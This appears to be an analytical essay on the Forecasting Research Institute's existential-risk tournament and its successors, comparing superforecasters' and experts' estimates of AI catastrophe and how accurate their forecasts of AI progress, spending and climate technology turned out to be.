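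The date is hard to interpret because displacement need not be bad. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether people would count as displaced if they chose to follow AI advisers that served their interests, or gradually turned themselves into AIs. Some participants also said they did not necessarily see displacement as a bad outcome.

FRI then asked about severe harm over the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

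| When AI causes severe harm | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than their total because each is a separate median.)

Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that much of the disagreement is about timing. Timing explains part of it, but the groups also expected different kinds of harm. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's median forecasts for the three ways AI might cause extinction add up to 15.5%. The skeptics' add up to about 0.06%, so nearly all the harm they expected this century was misery or mass death short of extinction. The groups nearly agreed on the chance that AI would cause something terrible, but they differed much more on whether it would end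 humanity.

### Different starting points

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Skeptics started from the fact that humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and found it more surprising that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

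One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, described how this affects the calculation. Skeptics list the steps that must go wrong for humanity to die out, concerned participants list the steps that must go right for it to survive, and each group multiplies the probabilities on its list. If each list has five steps with even odds, the skeptics' method gives about a 3% chance of extinction, while the other gives about a 3% chance of survival. Both calculations are valid if every step is necessary and each probability takes account of the steps before it. The result depends heavily on which list a person thinks to write, and evidence about any one step does little to settle which list to use.

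The groups also disagreed about how much to trust an untested chain of reasoning. Skeptics pointed to earlier failed predictions of technological disaster, such as those about the Y2K computer bug. The concerned group replied that past cases are a poor guide to something without precedent.

The worldview explanation has the least direct evidence. FRI did not measure anyone's worldview or test whether the same people disagree in similar ways about other subjects. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred a difference in worldview from what participants wrote and from how little each side would learn if the other changed its mind. They also noticed that skeptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether personality plays a part, but have not tested this.

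### Bias or reasonable disagreement

In 2025 Rosenberg and colleagues published the follow-up, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle mentions only the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the 2024 report's subtitle mentioned its "potential and pitfalls".

Karger and colleagues offered a psychological explanation for the XPT's result in the *International Journal of Forecasting* the same year. They argue that the lack of movement is easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought than if they were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future. In their account, people look for such evidence more freely when the outcome will come too late to embarrass them. They report in support that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but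 not for the short run, and overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts for AI.

Both findings have more innocent explanations. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous around mid-century would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimates could come from people expecting others to think as they do, which may also have lowered worried experts' reciprocal scores. The evidence also covers only the worried side, although skeptics are just as safe from embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100.

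The main alternative explanation is that reasonable people who start from different assumptions can continue to disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same beliefs, know each other's current estimates and know each other to be rational. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on how groups should act when their members disagree, points out that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. People who start with different beliefs may not move closer together even when they see the same evidence. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. Each should double the odds, which moves the first to 0.2% and the second to 40%.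 They have interpreted the evidence in the same way, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40.

The follow-up fits this account somewhat better than it fits simple bias. Three concerned participants lowered their estimates when governments took AI more seriously than they had expected, which people looking only for confirmation would be unlikely to do. The debate had given participants new arguments but little new evidence about the world, so they had less reason to change their estimates. People in such projects do sometimes change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, and about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

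Both explanations could be partly right, and the cruxes offer a way to tell them apart. In 2023, participants wrote down how their estimates would change if particular events happened by 2030. If those events happen and participants then find reasons not to update their estimates, bias will look like the better explanation.

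## What the resolved questions and later forecasts show

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The total is much higher than the 59 that participants complained about, presumably because many questions asked about several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

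### AI progress

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more than domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Test | What it measures | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
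| MMLU | Answering multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Solving problems from the leading contest for school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but how strongly depends on how the four tests are combined. The tests weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have been wrong on all four. Treating them as one event and comparing the average probabilities makes the results 2.5 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the probabilities, as if the tests were independent, would give a factor of about 65. The experts had also considered each result less likely than not.

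In an earlier contest, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other tests between 2021 and 2023. There too, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Some XPT participants knew about this kind of error. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) lists faster-than-predicted recent progress among the teams' arguments for expecting powerful AI sooner.

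Superforecasters also underestimated spending. FRI asked how much the computing for the largest AI training run would cost by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives medians of $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts from all fields. The research group Epoch AI put the largest run of 2023 at $60 million, which was already above the superforecasters' median and equal to the experts'. Some teams had argued that costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting their budgets, and that developers were running short of text to train on. One team suggested that recent spending might have been "just researchers showing off". Another, discussing how quickly training was becoming more efficient, thought that such fast growth would "usually revert to the mean".

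### Accuracy across all the topics

Neither group did clearly better over the full set of 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

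Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but they captured only 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Part of the AI experts' advantage may therefore come from a general tendency among specialists to expect their own technology to advance quickly.

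Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule. The XPT's headline figures for extinction are also medians, which is a point in their favour, but a median cannot remove an error that most of the group shares, as happened with the AI forecasts.

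FRI also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens one argument for the low estimates, which was that people with high reciprocal scores tended to give them, because that pattern disappeared when FRI scored participants against real events. A modest link could still exist. There were few questions, and participants could answer many of them by predicting no change, so luck had a large effect on who ranked as accurate.

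### Whether errors about progress carry over to risk

Superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk rested partly on their belief that progress would be slow, so faster progress is a reason to raise them, perhaps to about 1%. That was their median for extinction when FRI told them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, and it was still only about a sixth of the AI experts' 6%. It may understate the effect of faster progress, because the assumption covers any arrival date up to 2070, and AGI in 2030 would leave people much less time to prepare than AGI in 2069.

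Hadshar's comparison with a model built by Epoch AI also suggests that expecting slow progress was only part of the reason for superforecasters' doubts. The model estimates when developers will have enough computing power, and good enough algorithms, for AI to match people at a task that could transform the world. It gives a 76% chance of this by 2070 with Epoch's own figures for spending and algorithms, and 53% with the superforecasters' slower figures. Yet when FRI asked superforecasters directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, their median was 3.75%. The two questions differ, because FRI defined the term by a jump in world output, but the slower figures still explain only 23 points of the gap and leave about 49 unexplained. Superforecasters may have doubted that capable AI would transform the economy, or that such a model could predict it, and the resolved questions don't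 test either belief.

The experts also underestimated AI progress. If faster progress than expected should raise estimates of risk, it should raise theirs too, and the gap between the groups could remain. Faster progress also does not settle whether AI would kill everyone. An AI that can win a mathematics medal may or may not have goals that conflict with human survival, and its mathematical ability does not make people in remote places easier to reach. Participants in the 2023 follow-up disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would raise or lower the risk. The scored forecasts are a good reason to distrust superforecasters' dates for powerful AI, but a much weaker reason to replace their estimates of extinction risk with the experts'.

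### Whether forecasters improved

The XPT closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants, unlike later forecasters, could not take it into account. In 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel that August. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the panel and other sources with what happened.

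| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in skilled-human time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
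| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The order was the same in the XPT.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In December 2024, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. LEAP's experts were closer, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert still gave only a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping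 to, by 2040. In summer 2026, top forecasters put the chance of AI solving one that year at 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

Todd's explanation for the low forecasts resembles the XPT team's remark about reverting to the mean. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

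Todd chose which forecasts to include in his review, so it is not a systematic scoring like FRI's. He had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows milder errors. In the survey it reviews, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the larger errors were also underestimates, by 20 percentage points on a test of hacking skill and almost 13 on a test of simple computer tasks. Alexander adds that some experts doubt AI forecasts have a problem at all.

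Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. So far, forecasters have predicted AI's economic effects better than its abilities. This somewhat supports the skeptics in the 2023 follow-up, who thought that societies might be slow to use powerful AI.

### Newer estimates of AI risk

In LEAP's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, given either slow or rapid progress by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines catastrophe much as the XPT did. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

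In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the dashboard's first results, along with the estimates LEAP experts gave without assuming anything about AI progress.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
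| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

LEAP's experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would. Forecasters argued in their rationales that faster progress would leave governments and the public less time to adapt.

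In the ninth survey, superforecasters gave a median 70% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. Such a disaster would be much smaller than the AI catastrophe that superforecasters put at 2.13% in the XPT. The post on the survey gives no superforecaster median for AI catastrophe, so it does not show whether that forecast has changed.

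AIRO's figures are the medians of four models' answers: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The models' answers differed a good deal. For 2050, Opus 5's was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. FRI argues that the figures should be taken seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill. That test covers short-run questions, so it has the same limit as the superforecasters' own record. Some of its questions also come with a market price that forecasters can see, but no such price exists for a catastrophe in 2100. *The copier line*, an analysis of the questions with prices, found that 437 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price.

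The models' forecasts also can't be treated as independent of the XPT's and LEAP's estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and reads sources before answering, so it may come across those estimates.

### Comparing the new figures with the XPT

The XPT, LEAP and AIRO all use a threshold of about 10% of humanity. Subtracting each group's median for AI from its median for any cause gives a rough estimate of the risk from all other causes.

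| Catastrophe by 2100 | From AI | From any cause | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 9.05% | 6.9 |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 12% | 20% | 8 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| AIRO's AI models, 2026 | 12.3% | 19% | 6.7 |

(In the XPT row for experts, the first figure comes from AI experts and the second from experts in all fields.)

The estimates for AI differ almost sixfold, while the risk from everything else stays between 5 and 8 points. Differences between medians are only approximate, but they suggest that most of the disagreement about total risk is about AI. The figures don't show how AI now ranks against nuclear war. AIRO tracks biological and cyber risks separately, but it uses different thresholds for them, which economic damage can meet without any deaths. FRI's description of the dashboard mentions no separate forecast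 for nuclear war.

The drop in the expert median from 12% in the XPT to 5% in LEAP does not show that experts have become less worried since 2022. LEAP surveyed different people, and the XPT's experts had unusually strong ties to effective altruism. The XPT's participants also debated in teams for months, and some counted a nuclear war started by AI as an AI catastrophe, which LEAP's wording about direct causes might exclude. The published LEAP and AIRO medians are for catastrophe, so they do not update the XPT's extinction medians of 0.38% and 3%.

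Changes within LEAP are easier to interpret because the Forecasting Research Institute can compare the same people's answers. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" grew from 38% in the first survey to 53% in the eighth. Among superforecasters, the most common answer moved from technology of the decade to technology of the century. Both groups now expect AI to have a larger effect, though this doesn't show that they think it is more dangerous.

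### The questions due in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, although only five AI experts answered. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09.

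Participants also forecast when a single AI system would meet four conditions. It must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' was 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2100. If such a system appears in 2029 or 2030, the date will be outside the superforecasters' range but inside the experts'.

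Other questions cover labour force participation in rich countries, software's share of the US economy, and the cost of green hydrogen. The hydrogen question will show whether forecasters were wrong about climate technology or only expected progress too early. FRI also plans to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk. The extinction questions for 2030 will provide almost no useful evidence, because both groups thought extinction from AI by then was so unlikely that its absence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.0002.
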